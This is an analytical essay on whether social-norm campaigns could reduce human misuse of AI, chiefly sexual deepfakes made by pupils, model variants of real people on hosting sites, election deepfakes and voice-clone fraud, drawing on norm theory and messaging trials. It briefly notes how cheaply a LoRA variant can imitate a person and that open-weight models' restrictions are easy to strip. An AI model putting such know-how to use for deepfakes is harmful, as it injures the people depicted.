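# Norm campaigns against AI misuse: what they can change among users and developers

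## What a norm campaign is, and what counts as AI misuse

A norm campaign is an organised effort to change behaviour by changing what people believe others do, approve of or will punish. Campaigners have targeted drink-driving and heavy drinking by students, usually with some help from the law and often with backing from an advocacy group. AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system in a way that harms other people. It ranges from teenagers faking nude pictures of classmates to criminals cloning the voice of a victim's relative to ask for money, but does not include harm from a system's own mistakes.

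At Radnor High School in Pennsylvania, a freshman spent $250 on a subscription to Movely, an app from Apple's App Store, and allegedly used it to put the faces of five girls at his school onto nude bodies. His friends seem to have known. 404 Media reported in *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* that when his parents took his phone away, one friend asked whether he had admitted what the app was or only that he had spent the money. He told his friends the purchase was "worth every penny." One of the girls later texted her mother that the boys were defending him and denying that they had seen anything.

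Such pictures are sexual deepfakes, which are sexual images or videos of a real person made with AI and without that person's consent. They keep appearing in schools. Two boys at another Pennsylvania school, both 14 at the time, admitted making about 350 images of at least 59 girls under 18 and received probation (Scolforo, 2026, *Two private school boys get probation for using AI*). A 13-year-old in Wisconsin made a deepfake from a photograph of a classmate's bat mitzvah and shared it on Snapchat (The Markup, 2025).

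The Radnor boy bought access to an app, which would have relied on a model that someone else trained. San Francisco's city attorney, who has sued the operators of several "undressing" websites, alleges that the sites run on freely available models. He also alleges that versions further trained to produce pornography keep circulating even after the original developers add safeguards, KQED reported. On Civitai, a website for sharing AI image models, users could post "bounties" asking others to build a model of a particular real person, with a reward in a virtual currency that can be bought with real money. At least one bounty named a private person with no significant presence online, 404 Media found in *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People*. Movely may have run on something else entirely, but a picture like the boy's could plausibly involve a schoolboy, a hobbyist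 who builds the model and a company that hosts it.

A campaign would have to approach each of them differently. The boy has friends whose opinion he evidently cares about. The builder may be anonymous and live anywhere, but he works among other hobbyists who download, praise and sometimes pay for what he makes, so the people around him may encourage the misuse. The host is a business with banks, investors and legislators to worry about. Civitai eventually banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Users then moved some of the banned models to another site, Hugging Face, which hosted over 5,000 of them according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Any campaign aimed at one company faces this problem of displacement,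 in which a behaviour moves to another place or tool instead of stopping.

### When a rule is a social norm

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people follow on condition that they expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and expect enough others to think they should (a normative expectation). Her later book *Norms in the Wild* (2017) applies this definition to practices such as child marriage.

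The opening chapter of the 2006 book, *The Rules We Live By*, sets the definition out formally. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P consists of people who

- know that R exists and applies to situations of type S; and
- prefer to conform to R in those situations, provided they believe (a) that enough of P conforms to R and (b) that enough of P expects them to conform. For some people (b) is too weak, and they must also believe that the others want them to conform and may punish or reward them.

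Bicchieri calls these people conditional followers. A norm exists when there are enough of them, but the population follows it only when enough of them also believe that the conditions hold. People differ in how many others they need to see complying. So a norm can exist without being followed. Most pupils in a school might be willing to refuse to look at a deepfake of a classmate if they thought their friends would refuse too, but look anyway because they think their friends won't. A campaign in that school would have to change what pupils believe about each other, not their values.

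The definition also requires S to be a mixed-motive game, a situation where interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. Bicchieri's example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player who cares only about the payoff defects whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. A player who follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then cheating someone who cooperated, and finally cooperating and being cheated. This player does best to match the other's choice, so the decision depends on what they expect the other to do, and a campaign can try to change that expectation.

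Sexual deepfakes fit the model only loosely. The girl in the picture gains nothing from the exchange, and the boys whose opinion matters to the maker mostly don't face the risk she does. A rule against making such pictures probably has to depend more on what friends would think of the maker than on any benefit they share by following it.

Plenty of regular behaviour has nothing to do with norms. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not she expects anyone else to. When many people each do something for their own reasons, she calls it a custom. A review of her 2017 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a group whose members all eat a food because it tastes good. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's centre for the study of norms make the same distinction about drinking. They say people follow a social norm when they drink heavily because their friends do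 it and reward it, but not when they drink alone without thinking about what their friends do. A boy who makes deepfakes in his bedroom and tells nobody may be like the solitary drinker, in which case learning that his classmates disapprove would give him little reason to stop. Private conduct is also hard to change because people who comply only when they fear punishment may support a rule in public and break it where nobody can see.

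A moral conviction, unlike a social norm, does not depend on other people. A pupil who would never make such a picture, whatever her friends did, needs no campaign, though a campaign may depend on her saying so openly. Laws carry formal sanctions, while the penalties for breaking a social norm range from gossip to ostracism. Neither conviction nor law determines what people do. Bicchieri describes a culture where many people personally condemn corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, yet bribery is still common and tolerated. In a small parallel from Radnor, the boy's friends brought up his parents' disapproval in their messages, although Pennsylvania had criminalised malicious deepfakes in 2024.

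The boundaries between the categories can blur, since a custom may gradually become a norm, or the reverse. The categories matter because the remedies differ between them.

Psychologists who test norm messages use a slightly different vocabulary, which campaigners have largely adopted. For them a descriptive norm is what people believe others in their group do, and an injunctive norm is what people believe those others approve or disapprove of. (Bicchieri keeps "descriptive norm" for rules such as fashions, where people just want to match one another.) The reference group is the people whose behaviour and approval matter to someone deciding how to act, and it is often small. Bicchieri notes that where mothers avoid breastfeeding newborns, the expected disapproval of mothers-in-law can matter especially. For a 14-year-old, the reference group may be half a dozen boys in a group chat, and a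 national advertisement could fail to reach any of them.

### Three levers

Messages about norms try to change expectations directly. The campaigner tells people how few of their peers do something, or how many object to it, in the hope that those who had guessed wrong will adjust. The message has to be true, the audience has to believe it, and the peers have to be people the audience cares about. Such messages can also make a problem seem common. For example, a headline meant to alarm parents by saying that deepfakes are everywhere in schools may lead pupils to think that making them is normal. Researchers call it a boomerang effect when a campaign increases the behaviour it was meant to reduce.

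Legal reinforcement deters the behaviour through penalties. It may also signal that the community disapproves, which lawyers call the expressive effect of law, and this influences even people who don't expect the law to be enforced against them. Law can also reach suppliers that school campaigns would not. In June 2025 the San Francisco City Attorney (2025) announced that Briver LLC, which allegedly operated two deepfake websites, had agreed to a permanent injunction and $100,000 in civil penalties. Cases against users alone leave the tools available. In southern Spain a juvenile court sentenced 15 pupils to a year of probation over nude images of their classmates, but the tool used to make them stayed online, according to KSTP's *San Francisco goes after websites that make AI deepfake nudes*.

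Advocacy organisations keep pressure on legislators and companies. They collect cases, bring victims and their families to meet legislators, and go back to companies after news coverage has faded. They can also make disapproval visible to people who had assumed there was none. These organisations range from a parents' group at one school to a national lobby, and either may find that the best way to influence a website is through the firm that processes the site's card payments.

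### Models, variants, hosts and licences

Image generators and chatbots run on models. A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training on huge collections of pictures or text. Some developers keep the file on their own servers. Users send in requests, and the company can refuse them, record them or close an account. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) explains that users of such a model can remove restrictions much more easily, and that the developer generally cannot see what they ask for.

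Keeping a model's weights private doesn't guarantee that people won't misuse it. In a lawsuit that Michigan Public describes, a woman in Wyoming alleges that her stepfather used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph of her as a child. But a company that keeps its model private can change the filters for all users at once, which it can't do for copies of an open-weight model already on other people's computers.

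A model variant is a version of an open-weight model that someone has trained further for a narrower purpose, such as drawing in one artist's style or reproducing one person's face. Many builders use LoRA, a technique that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers to add to it. According to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), 20 images and about 15 minutes on a powerful graphics card can be enough to make a variant that imitates a particular person.

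Builders share variants on hosting sites, where people upload and download models. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) examines three of these sites, Hugging Face, Civitai and GitHub. It opens with a case from 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher took GPT-J, an open text model, and trained it further on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, a forum known for far-right hate. He let the variant, GPT-4chan, post more than 30,000 times on that board and uploaded it to Hugging Face, where anyone could download it with one click. Hugging Face had no policy for such a model. Its chief executive called the experiment inappropriate but was at first prepared to leave the model up, with more warnings and without the one-click features. Staff later blocked access completely. One user protested that "a model is a tool," and the objection has some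 force, because such a model could help researchers detect abuse as well as help others produce it. A host therefore has to judge uses it cannot see.

A licence sets out what people may legally do with a model after they download it. Conventional open-source licences let people run software for any purpose, a principle the free-software movement calls Freedom 0. A use-restricted licence lets anyone download the model but forbids listed harmful uses. Hugging Face has promoted licences as a way to govern models after download. Someone who ignores the terms still has a working copy, however, so much of a licence's effect depends on whether other developers treat a breach as shameful.

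### The behaviours at issue

A norm campaign could target users who make, share or watch sexual deepfakes. These are separate acts, and a boy who would never make a deepfake may still share one. It could also target developers who build and share models that serve misuse, whether on purpose, like the builder who answers a bounty for a model of a private person's face, or by ignoring the misuse. Hosting sites belong in this second group because they decide what stays up.

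The remaining behaviour is how developers release their models: whether to publish the weights, what to filter out of the training data, and whether to use staged release, which means widening access in steps after each round of checks. Approval can push developers the wrong way here too. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, said in 2022 that it had filtered sexual material out of the training data for version 2. Some users objected, and one called the change censorship. The plaintiffs in the class action now accuse the company of loosening its safeguards afterwards to win users back, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. Stability AI told reporters that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong."

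Norms have less influence over other misuses. A fraudster who clones a voice to rob a pensioner already knows that nearly everyone condemns it, and his reference group, if he has one, is other fraudsters. With help for cyber or biological attacks, the difficulty is the number of people who must comply. Sexual deepfakes do mostly additive harm, which shrinks in proportion to the number of people who comply, so if half the boys who would have made such pictures decide against it, many girls are spared. An engineered pathogen is a weakest-link harm, for which one person or developer who does not comply is enough, so a campaign that persuaded 99 people in 100 could still fail.

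## Checking whether social norms hold a misuse in place

Changing what people believe about one another will reduce a misuse only if those beliefs help keep it going. Campaigners can check this beforehand by asking five questions in order, with each answer narrowing the next question.

1. Who does it? "Boys of 14 and 15 at one school" is a more useful answer than "internet users".
2. Who sees it? People who act alone and tell nobody give their peers nothing to approve or condemn.
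3. Whose approval matters to them? Their reference group may be a few friends, a professional circle or other criminals.
4. Do they misjudge what those people think? If their friends really do approve, a truthful message about friends' opinions will not discourage them and may do the opposite.
5. Does it help if only some of them stop? For some harms, one person who carries on is enough.

If norms don't hold the misuse in place, money would usually go further on a law, a technical safeguard or pressure on a company than on a norm campaign.

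### Pluralistic ignorance

Members of a group often go along in public with a practice that most of them privately doubt, each assuming that the others believe in it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and their standard example is drinking at American universities. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, describe a 1986 survey that asked students to pick the statement closest to their own view of drinking, and then the one closest to the general view on campus. Almost two thirds chose for themselves the moderate statement that getting drunk occasionally was fine if it didn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of the two more permissive statements, but over 60% thought that one of those two described the general view on campus.

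In 1993 Prentice and a colleague found much the same at Princeton. Students from all four years rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than both the average student and their own friends. Over time, men's private attitudes moved towards the view they wrongly attributed to the average student, so a mistaken belief about a norm can help create it.

Schroeder and Prentice then tested whether exposing the mistake changes behaviour. Soon after arriving at Princeton, first-year students watched a seven-minute video of drinking scenes and discussed drinking for 20 minutes in groups led by an older student. Randomly assigned groups talked about either how students misread each other or how to make responsible decisions. Four to six months later, students who had talked about the misreading reported having 3.10 drinks a week, and the others 5.05. The evidence is thin because it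 comes from about 140 students' reports of their own drinking, the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = .05), and there was no comparison group without a discussion.

The discussion does not seem to have taught the students a new norm, since both groups later gave similar estimates of how comfortable the average student was with drinking. In the groups that discussed decisions, though, students who feared disapproval most tended to drink in line with what they thought the average student accepted. This tendency was weaker among those who had learned about the misreading. Perhaps it was enough to know that support for heavy drinking was not unanimous. If the same is true of deepfakes, a boy under pressure to laugh at one may only need to learn that some of his friends are uncomfortable too.

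To establish pluralistic ignorance, researchers have to ask people both whether they condemn a misuse and whether they think their friends do, then compare the answers. A survey showing only that most people condemn it is not enough, because they may already know that about each other.

### Convention traps

A harmful practice can also persist when people judge each other's views correctly. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argues that footbinding lasted about a thousand years in China this way. Families expected that no one would let a son marry a woman with natural feet. A family that stopped on its own would have spoiled its daughter's chances of marriage, so even parents who hated the practice kept it up. Edicts against it in 1665 and 1847 failed.

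In 1874 missionaries in China founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Mackie explains its success with a diagram from the economist Thomas Schelling. If enough families pledge together, they are better off than before, because the benefits of natural feet outweigh having fewer families to marry into. Once the number of pledged families passes a higher threshold, the tipping point, everyone else does better by joining them. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the proportion with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919.

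Later research has weakened this explanation. *Economic correlates of footbinding* uses interviews with 7,683 elderly women from 12 inland provinces. Girls who did handicraft work, particularly for sale, were more likely to have had bound feet, and those who knew of a government ban were no less likely than others to have had them. Earlier research by the same project found that for most women binding made no significant difference to their marriage prospects, and that the custom ended while women still believed it did. On this account, changes in the value of girls' work may have mattered more than anything reformers said. But the interviews did not test the effect of pledges, and the custom had ended decades earlier in cities and on the coast, where the reformers were based.

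Mackie predicted that pledges would help end genital cutting in Africa. Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and colleagues studied the practice in Sudan and found that families in the same community differed a great deal in what they thought and did. In a summary by the University of Zurich, Vogt warned that a public declaration might gather the families already inclined to stop and have little or no effect on the rest. An AI pledge could fail in the same way if the only companies that sign it had no plans to do what it forbids.

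Boys who make sexual deepfakes probably aren't caught in a convention trap, since a boy who stops loses nothing comparable to the marriage a daughter could lose if her family alone gave up footbinding. Political parties and AI companies could be closer to one if each worries about being the only one to stop. But their problem often looks more like the prisoner's dilemma, because a party may still gain by making a deceptive video after all its rivals have given them up. Parents, by contrast, had no reason to go back to footbinding once enough families around them had abandoned it. A pledge among rivals therefore needs somebody to check it and penalties for breaking it.

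### Forecasting a campaign's effect

Even when beliefs about others matter, it is hard to forecast how far behaviour will change. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, shows why by imagining a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. One has a threshold of 0 and breaks a window unprompted. The person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99, until all 100 are rioting.

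If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, one person breaks a window, nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends. The average threshold has gone from 49.5 to 49.51.

The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose thresholds are at or below x, and r(t) the share who have joined by time t. Everyone whose threshold is at or below r(t) will have joined by the next step, so

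r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops at the first point where F(r) = r. Small changes in the shape of F can move that point a long way. When Granovetter spread the thresholds in a bell curve around an average of 25, a standard deviation just below about 12.2 produced around six rioters and one just above it produced nearly 100.

Suppose that 100 boys could be drawn into sharing deepfakes and that their thresholds also run from 0 to 99. A campaign that persuades the 50 boys with the highest thresholds never to share one leaves 50 boys sharing. A campaign that only raises one boy's threshold from 1 to 2 leaves only one boy sharing. Judging the campaigns by the number of minds changed would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

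Chance can also make groups from the same population behave differently. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 99%. About 37% of the crowds would contain no one prepared to start, and in about another 14% one person would start and nobody would follow. So about half the crowds would stay more or less quiet while others rioted. Friendships also affect who joins. Suppose someone will join once half of a crowd has joined, and 48 out of 100 have. If 15 of that person's 20 friends are among the 48, and friends count double, the proportion becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins.

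These examples may make behaviour look more fragile than it is. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who usually act on their thresholds but occasionally join too early, hold back or drop out. A few such errors can carry the group across a gap like the missing person with a threshold of 1. Outcomes then follow the group's general leanings more closely, especially in larger groups. Teenagers certainly make such errors, but a friendship group is small, so the effect may be weaker there. Both papers also rely on calculations and simulations, not observations of real groups.

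A campaign that shifts average attitudes by 10% need not cut deepfakes by 10%. It might do nothing in most schools and nearly end deepfakes in a few, so a pilot in one school is weak evidence of whether it works. Trials need many schools, and their reports should give the spread of results as well as the average. It may also help to ask pupils how many of their friends would have to refuse to take part before they refused too, although pupils may not know the answer until someone sends them a picture.

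### Additive and weakest-link harm

The value of a partial success depends on the harm. If 10,000 people would otherwise make sexual deepfakes and 95% of them stop, the remaining 500 would still have many victims. The harm would fall, though by less than 95% if those 500 were the most prolific makers.

With a weakest-link harm, the same percentage achieves much less. Suppose 20 developers could each release a dangerous model, and each independently withholds it with a probability of 0.95. The probability that all of them withhold it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If each developer's probability rises to 0.99, the chance rises to 82%. For a 95% chance that nobody releases it, each would need to reach about 0.997. More developers make this harder, and with 50 of them at 0.99, the chance is only about 60%.

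The 36% chance of no release rests on the strong assumption that the 20 developers decide independently. If they all kept to a single shared decision that held 95% of the time, the chance would be 95%. Common rules could therefore be more effective than many separate good intentions. But developers who watch each other closely may also follow the first one to break the rules.

Delaying a release can be useful even when it is nearly certain to happen eventually. Suppose the 0.95 applies to each year separately. With 20 developers, the average wait for the first release is about 1.6 years. If a campaign permanently persuades 15 of them, leaving five who might still release, the average wait rises to about 4.4 years. That gives other people nearly three more years to develop vaccines, repair vulnerable software or pass laws, but the delay helps little if they do none of this.

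Friction, meaning added expense or inconvenience, reduces the number of people who misuse AI. A determined attacker may spend weeks getting around a safeguard, but many less committed people will give up if a harmful tool takes more than one click to reach.

### Sexual deepfakes among pupils

Sexual deepfakes among pupils look more suitable for a norm campaign than the other misuses considered here. The makers often know the victims, the makers' friends see or hear about the pictures, and each boy who stops making them spares someone harm.

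It is harder to tell whether such boys misjudge their friends. The drinking studies make it plausible, but a boy may think a fake nude is funny and be right that his friends agree. A school could find out by asking pupils, anonymously, what they think of making, sharing and looking at these pictures, and then what they think their friends would say. It should report boys' and girls' answers separately, because boys may already know that girls object and care much more about what other boys think. In that case, a poster saying "80% of pupils disapprove" could be true without showing boys what other boys think. The school can also ask whether pupils have ever made such a picture, but some will lie, and the question doesn't distinguish a boy who made one from a boy who made 300.

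Norm campaigns are less promising for adults who use "nudifying" websites. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, note that sexual deepfakes have spread widely while deceptive political ones have been rarer than many people feared. They argue that makers of sexual deepfakes have no long-term reputation to build, and that distributors have little fear of prosecution because the websites operate in legal grey areas or where nobody enforces the law. Their interviews were about political communication, so they infer this from the comparison rather than from what makers told them. They also cite research showing that members of sexual deepfake communities worry about legal consequences, which suggests that such users may respond more to the law than to disapproval from strangers.

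### AI in election campaigns

Politicians might be easy to influence because their jobs depend on public approval. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports an April 2024 survey that asked 1,199 Americans about 15 uses of AI by campaigns. About 68% of responses rated deepfakes that attack an opponent as a violation of norms. But 53% rated AI transcription the same way, so some of the objection is to AI in politics generally.

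Disapproval did not lead people to punish the parties. In a second study, with 1,985 people, reading about deceptive uses made respondents more worried and more likely to see a norm violation than reading about other uses, but it made no significant difference to how they rated the parties or the fairness of elections. In a third study, 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents read about deception by Democratic candidates, deception by Republican candidates, or nothing. Partisans saw deception by their own side as a norm violation but did not rate their party lower, and independents did not rate either party lower.

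The experiments used short written descriptions in a very polarised country, and asked about parties instead of individual candidates. A candidate caught in a real scandal might fare worse. Still, the results suggest that campaigners would gain little by telling parties how strongly voters object. AI companies may have more reason than parties to worry about the reaction to deception, because in the second study 38% of people who had read about it supported stopping AI development altogether, compared with 29% of those who had read nothing.

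People who make political content face a different audience. Daepp and colleagues interviewed 72 people, in Taiwan around its January 2024 election and in India just after its general election that year. The Indian interviewees included influencers, consultants and the founders of AI companies. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a marketing firm, said the industry was small and that if others caught him doing something shady, "I won't get work afterward." Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who makes AI videos, stopped for a while after a deepfake of a Bollywood actress caused a scandal and the prime minister condemned the technology. He and other technologists later published an ethical code, and he added a visible watermark to his work. Several creators made their use of AI obvious, for instance with cartoonish pictures of candidates, because this reduced the legal risk and still got the message across.

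This is good evidence that professional reputation can restrain people who have one to protect. It doesn't separate the effect of reputation from that of law, since creators also mentioned arrests and defamation, and people describing their own restraint have an incentive to exaggerate it. The researchers interviewed no creators in Taiwan. Neither reputation nor law works well on anonymous troll groups, foreign governments or "content farms", which build up social media accounts for advertising money or for sale and can delete old posts or change names.

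Some of these groups use AI to manipulate norms directly. One method, which Daepp and colleagues call "AIPasta", is to generate many differently worded versions of the same post. They cite an experiment in which people were more likely to take such posts for a genuine consensus than posts that repeated the same text. Pluralistic ignorance usually arises without anyone planning it, but here somebody may be paying to create it. A campaign that corrects false beliefs about public opinion would then have to continue for as long as the posts do.

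Harm to elections is mostly additive, because fewer deceptive posts mean fewer deceived voters. It could be closer to a weakest-link harm just before polling day. Daepp and colleagues found that deepfakes appeared mainly at moments such as the media blackout before an election, when a single fake might do damage before anyone could answer it.

### Voice-clone fraud

Voice-cloning fraud fails the test early, because fraudsters already know that people condemn fraud and commit it anyway. According to Daepp and colleagues, scammers are already breaking the law, so using AI adds no risk for them. Even a clumsy fake can be useful, because people who spot it stop replying and don't waste the scammer's time.

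Partial compliance would help, however, since each fraudster who gave up would mean fewer victims. Making misuse less convenient may achieve this more easily than disapproval. Indian fact-checkers told Daepp and colleagues that they saw fewer voice clones made with ElevenLabs software after the company introduced a fee of $1 a month. The fee was small, but paying it linked each user to an identifiable account. The fact-checkers were tracking misleading content, not bank fraud, and may have missed people who moved to another tool, so total misuse may not have fallen. Still, the example suggests that a campaign could usefully ask companies that sell voice cloning to verify who their users are, since their staff and customers may care whether the service is easy to abuse.

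### Rare catastrophic misuse

A person who wants help making a biological weapon may have no friends who know about the plan, or only friends who share the aim. Nearly everyone already condemns such an attack, so a campaign has no misperception to correct.

Norms are more likely to influence the developers who could supply the means for misuse than the attackers themselves. Developers of capable models are easier to identify, and they may care what other researchers think of them, even though many do not feel responsible for what strangers do with their work. A campaign could also encourage colleagues to report worrying requests or experiments. But if 20 developers could release a model and a campaign persuades 19, the last can still release it, so the campaign will probably delay misuse but cannot be relied on to prevent it.

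## Choosing a message: what trials of norm messaging found

Once a campaign has found that people misjudge their peers, it has to decide what to tell them. Researchers have tested norm messages on topics as different as hand-washing, electricity use and vegetarian meals, though none of the trials described here concerned AI. Most of the messages had little effect, and a few may have made things worse.

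### Three kinds of message

A descriptive message tells people what others do, such as "Book your NHS health check. 6 million people have already attended", quoted by Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues (2025) in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*. Such a message should work because what most people do is usually a fair guide to what is sensible. Some also compare the recipient with others. One trial sent letters to English doctors' practices telling them that 80% of practices had cut their antibiotic prescribing or held it steady, while theirs had raised it by more than 4%. A year later, those practices were prescribing no differently from practices that got no letter.

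An injunctive message tells people what others approve or disapprove of. In one experiment, students learned that the typical student thinks their peers should eat five servings of fruit and vegetables a day. Such messages rely on people wanting approval and fearing disapproval.

The two kinds can work against each other. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues warn in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (2006) that officials often try to rouse the public against bad behaviour by stressing how widespread it is. This also sends the message "Look at all the people who are doing it." They theorise that norms guide behaviour directly only when people have them in mind, so a campaign should draw attention only to the norm that supports its aim.

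A dynamic message says that behaviour is changing, usually in the form "more and more people are doing this". It suits cases where most people still behave badly, so that an honest descriptive message would discourage the rest. For example, "most model builders refuse to imitate real people" might be false on a site where "more and more builders refuse" is true. Sparkman and Walton, who proposed the idea in 2017, thought that people might conform early to a norm they expect to arrive, and that seeing others change might make them reconsider why they had believed change was impossible.

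### Theft in the Petrified Forest

Visitors to Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park were stealing more than a ton of fossilised wood a month, mostly in small pieces. Prominent signs told newcomers that thefts came to 14 tons a year. Cialdini and colleagues suspected that such messages contributed to the theft, and tested four signs of their own on 2,655 visitors over five weekends. They placed a sign at the start of a path for two hours, laid 20 marked pieces of wood along the path, and then counted how many were missing. They rotated the signs among three paths so that each sign appeared equally often on each path and at each time of day.

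| Wording of the sign | Pieces laid out | Share stolen |
|---|---|---|
| "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park" | 300 | 1.67% |
| "Please leave petrified wood in the park" | 300 | 5.33% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 300 | 5.00% |
| Many past visitors have removed the wood | 240 | 7.92% |

Visitors took about 19 of the 240 pieces of wood on paths where the sign mentioned many past thefts, and 5 of the 300 on paths where it asked them not to remove wood. The totals differ because of a rainstorm. Each sign also had a picture, and the one on the most successful sign showed a visitor stealing wood, with a red circle and bar over his hand.

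This study doesn't quite show that publicising a misdeed increases it, though campaigners often cite it as proof. Cialdini and colleagues had no paths without a sign, so they could not tell whether any sign increased theft or whether some only reduced it less than others. They also did not test the park's own sign. A journal club at the University of Helsinki pointed out that the park's word "vandalised" expresses disapproval, which the experimental sign about past thefts did not. Only about 55 pieces were stolen in the whole study, and one visitor could have taken several.

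The most successful sign was a polite request from the park. It did not mention what other visitors thought, so the term "injunctive" fits it only loosely. Telling visitors that nearly everyone leaves the wood alone worked no better than asking them to leave it. The study therefore supports asking people not to do something much more strongly than it supports telling them what the majority does.

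### Household electricity

In a study reported in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), Wesley Schultz and colleagues left notes on the doors of Californian homes comparing each household's electricity use with the neighbourhood average. Households moved towards the average they were shown, so those that had been using more cut back, but those that had been using less started using more, which is known as the boomerang effect.

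Some households also got a hand-drawn face, smiling if they used less than average and frowning if they used more. The increase disappeared among households that got a smiling face. Apparently, this mark of approval was enough for them to see that using less than average was good.

*Do descriptive norms messaging interventions backfire?* (Kuang, Delea and colleagues, 2020) describes the same risk in other fields, where people who already behave well sometimes behave worse after learning what is usual. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* (Tang, Rhodes and colleagues, 2021) notes that health workers may reduce their effort when they learn that they are doing better than their peers. Comparing people with the top 10% reduces this risk.

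Hunt Allcott's *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (2011) evaluated a much larger version of the idea. The company Opower mailed American households regular reports that compared their energy use with that of similar neighbours, praised low users and gave tips on saving energy. Opower chose at random which households got the reports, so Allcott could measure their effect by comparing those households with the rest. The reports reduced energy use slightly on average. The heaviest users saved the most, and the lightest hardly changed. Because the reports contained tips as well as comparisons, the trials can't show how much of the saving came from norms.

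Electricity use is an easier subject for norm messaging than deepfakes, for at least two reasons. Every household uses electricity, so each can compare its use with an average, and meters record that use without relying on people to report it. Most boys have never made a sexual deepfake, so for them the equivalent of the smiling face would be credit for something they did, such as deleting or reporting one.

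### The American anti-drug campaign

Between 1998 and 2004 the US Congress gave over $1.2 billion to the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, according to *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a review by GAO, Congress's auditors. The campaign bought television, radio and print advertisements aimed at children aged 9 to 18 and their parents. It seems to have affected beliefs about peers, although, unlike the drinking campaigns, it was not designed to correct them.

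Westat, a research company, evaluated the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign with academics from the University of Pennsylvania, at a cost of $42.7 million. Interviewers surveyed a national sample of young people at home four times between 1999 and 2004, asking which advertisements they had seen and whether they had used marijuana. The sample fell from 8,117 in the first survey to 5,126 in the last. *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) reports that most analyses found no effect. But at one round, young people who reported seeing more advertisements were less determined to avoid marijuana by the next survey, and had weaker anti-drug norms. Those who reported seeing more at the third survey were also more likely to have started using marijuana by the fourth, though this association was weak (coefficient 0.11, confidence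 interval 0.00 to 0.22).

GAO found that young people remembered and liked the advertisements. But those who saw more of them tended to believe more strongly that other young people used marijuana. In a passage reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign*, the evaluators suggested that this belief might link the advertisements to the bad results. A teenager who keeps seeing advertisements about refusing marijuana could reasonably conclude that many people are offering it.

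The evidence that the campaign did harm is weaker than the evidence that it did no good. The advertisements ran nationally, so nobody was randomly assigned to see them. The evaluators used statistical matching to compare young people who were equally likely to have seen them, but matching can miss differences that nobody measured. They also ran many analyses, so a few would probably have come out unfavourable by chance. The government office behind the campaign rejected the findings. Congress was more persuaded, and GAO later recorded that it gave the campaign $60 million of the $130 million requested for 2008, partly because of the audit.

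The campaign's replacement, "Above the Influence", linked avoiding marijuana with independence and personal ambitions. Michael Slater and colleagues found that young people who had seen it were less likely to take up marijuana, and they did not find the earlier signs of harm (quoted by Drug Policy Facts). Their study also compared people who reported seeing different amounts of advertising, so it has the same weakness. If the improvement is real, a message about what sort of person refuses may be safer than one about the pressure to join in.

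### Campaigns about student drinking

Almost half of four-year residential colleges in the United States had tried norm campaigns on drinking by the early 2000s. They typically put up posters with true statements such as "Most students have five or fewer drinks when they party." *Perception and Reality* (Wechsler et al., 2003) compared students' drinking in 1997, 1999 and 2001 at 37 colleges that used such campaigns and 61 that did not. None of seven measures of drinking fell at the colleges with campaigns, even where students had seen a lot of the material or the campaign had run for longer. Two measures, drinking in the past month and the total amount drunk, rose.

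Colleges had chosen whether to run a campaign, and those that did had more drinking to begin with, so the rises could reflect trends at heavy-drinking colleges. Wesley Perkins, who developed the approach, called the study seriously flawed and complained that it ignored controlled experiments (Hobart and William Smith Colleges, *Professor Notes Serious Flaws in Recent Harvard Study*, 2003). Michael Haines, who directed a national centre for such campaigns, said that colleges doing "lousy social norms" would get poor results. He may well be right, but a method that works only when experts run it is a poor choice for a busy head teacher.

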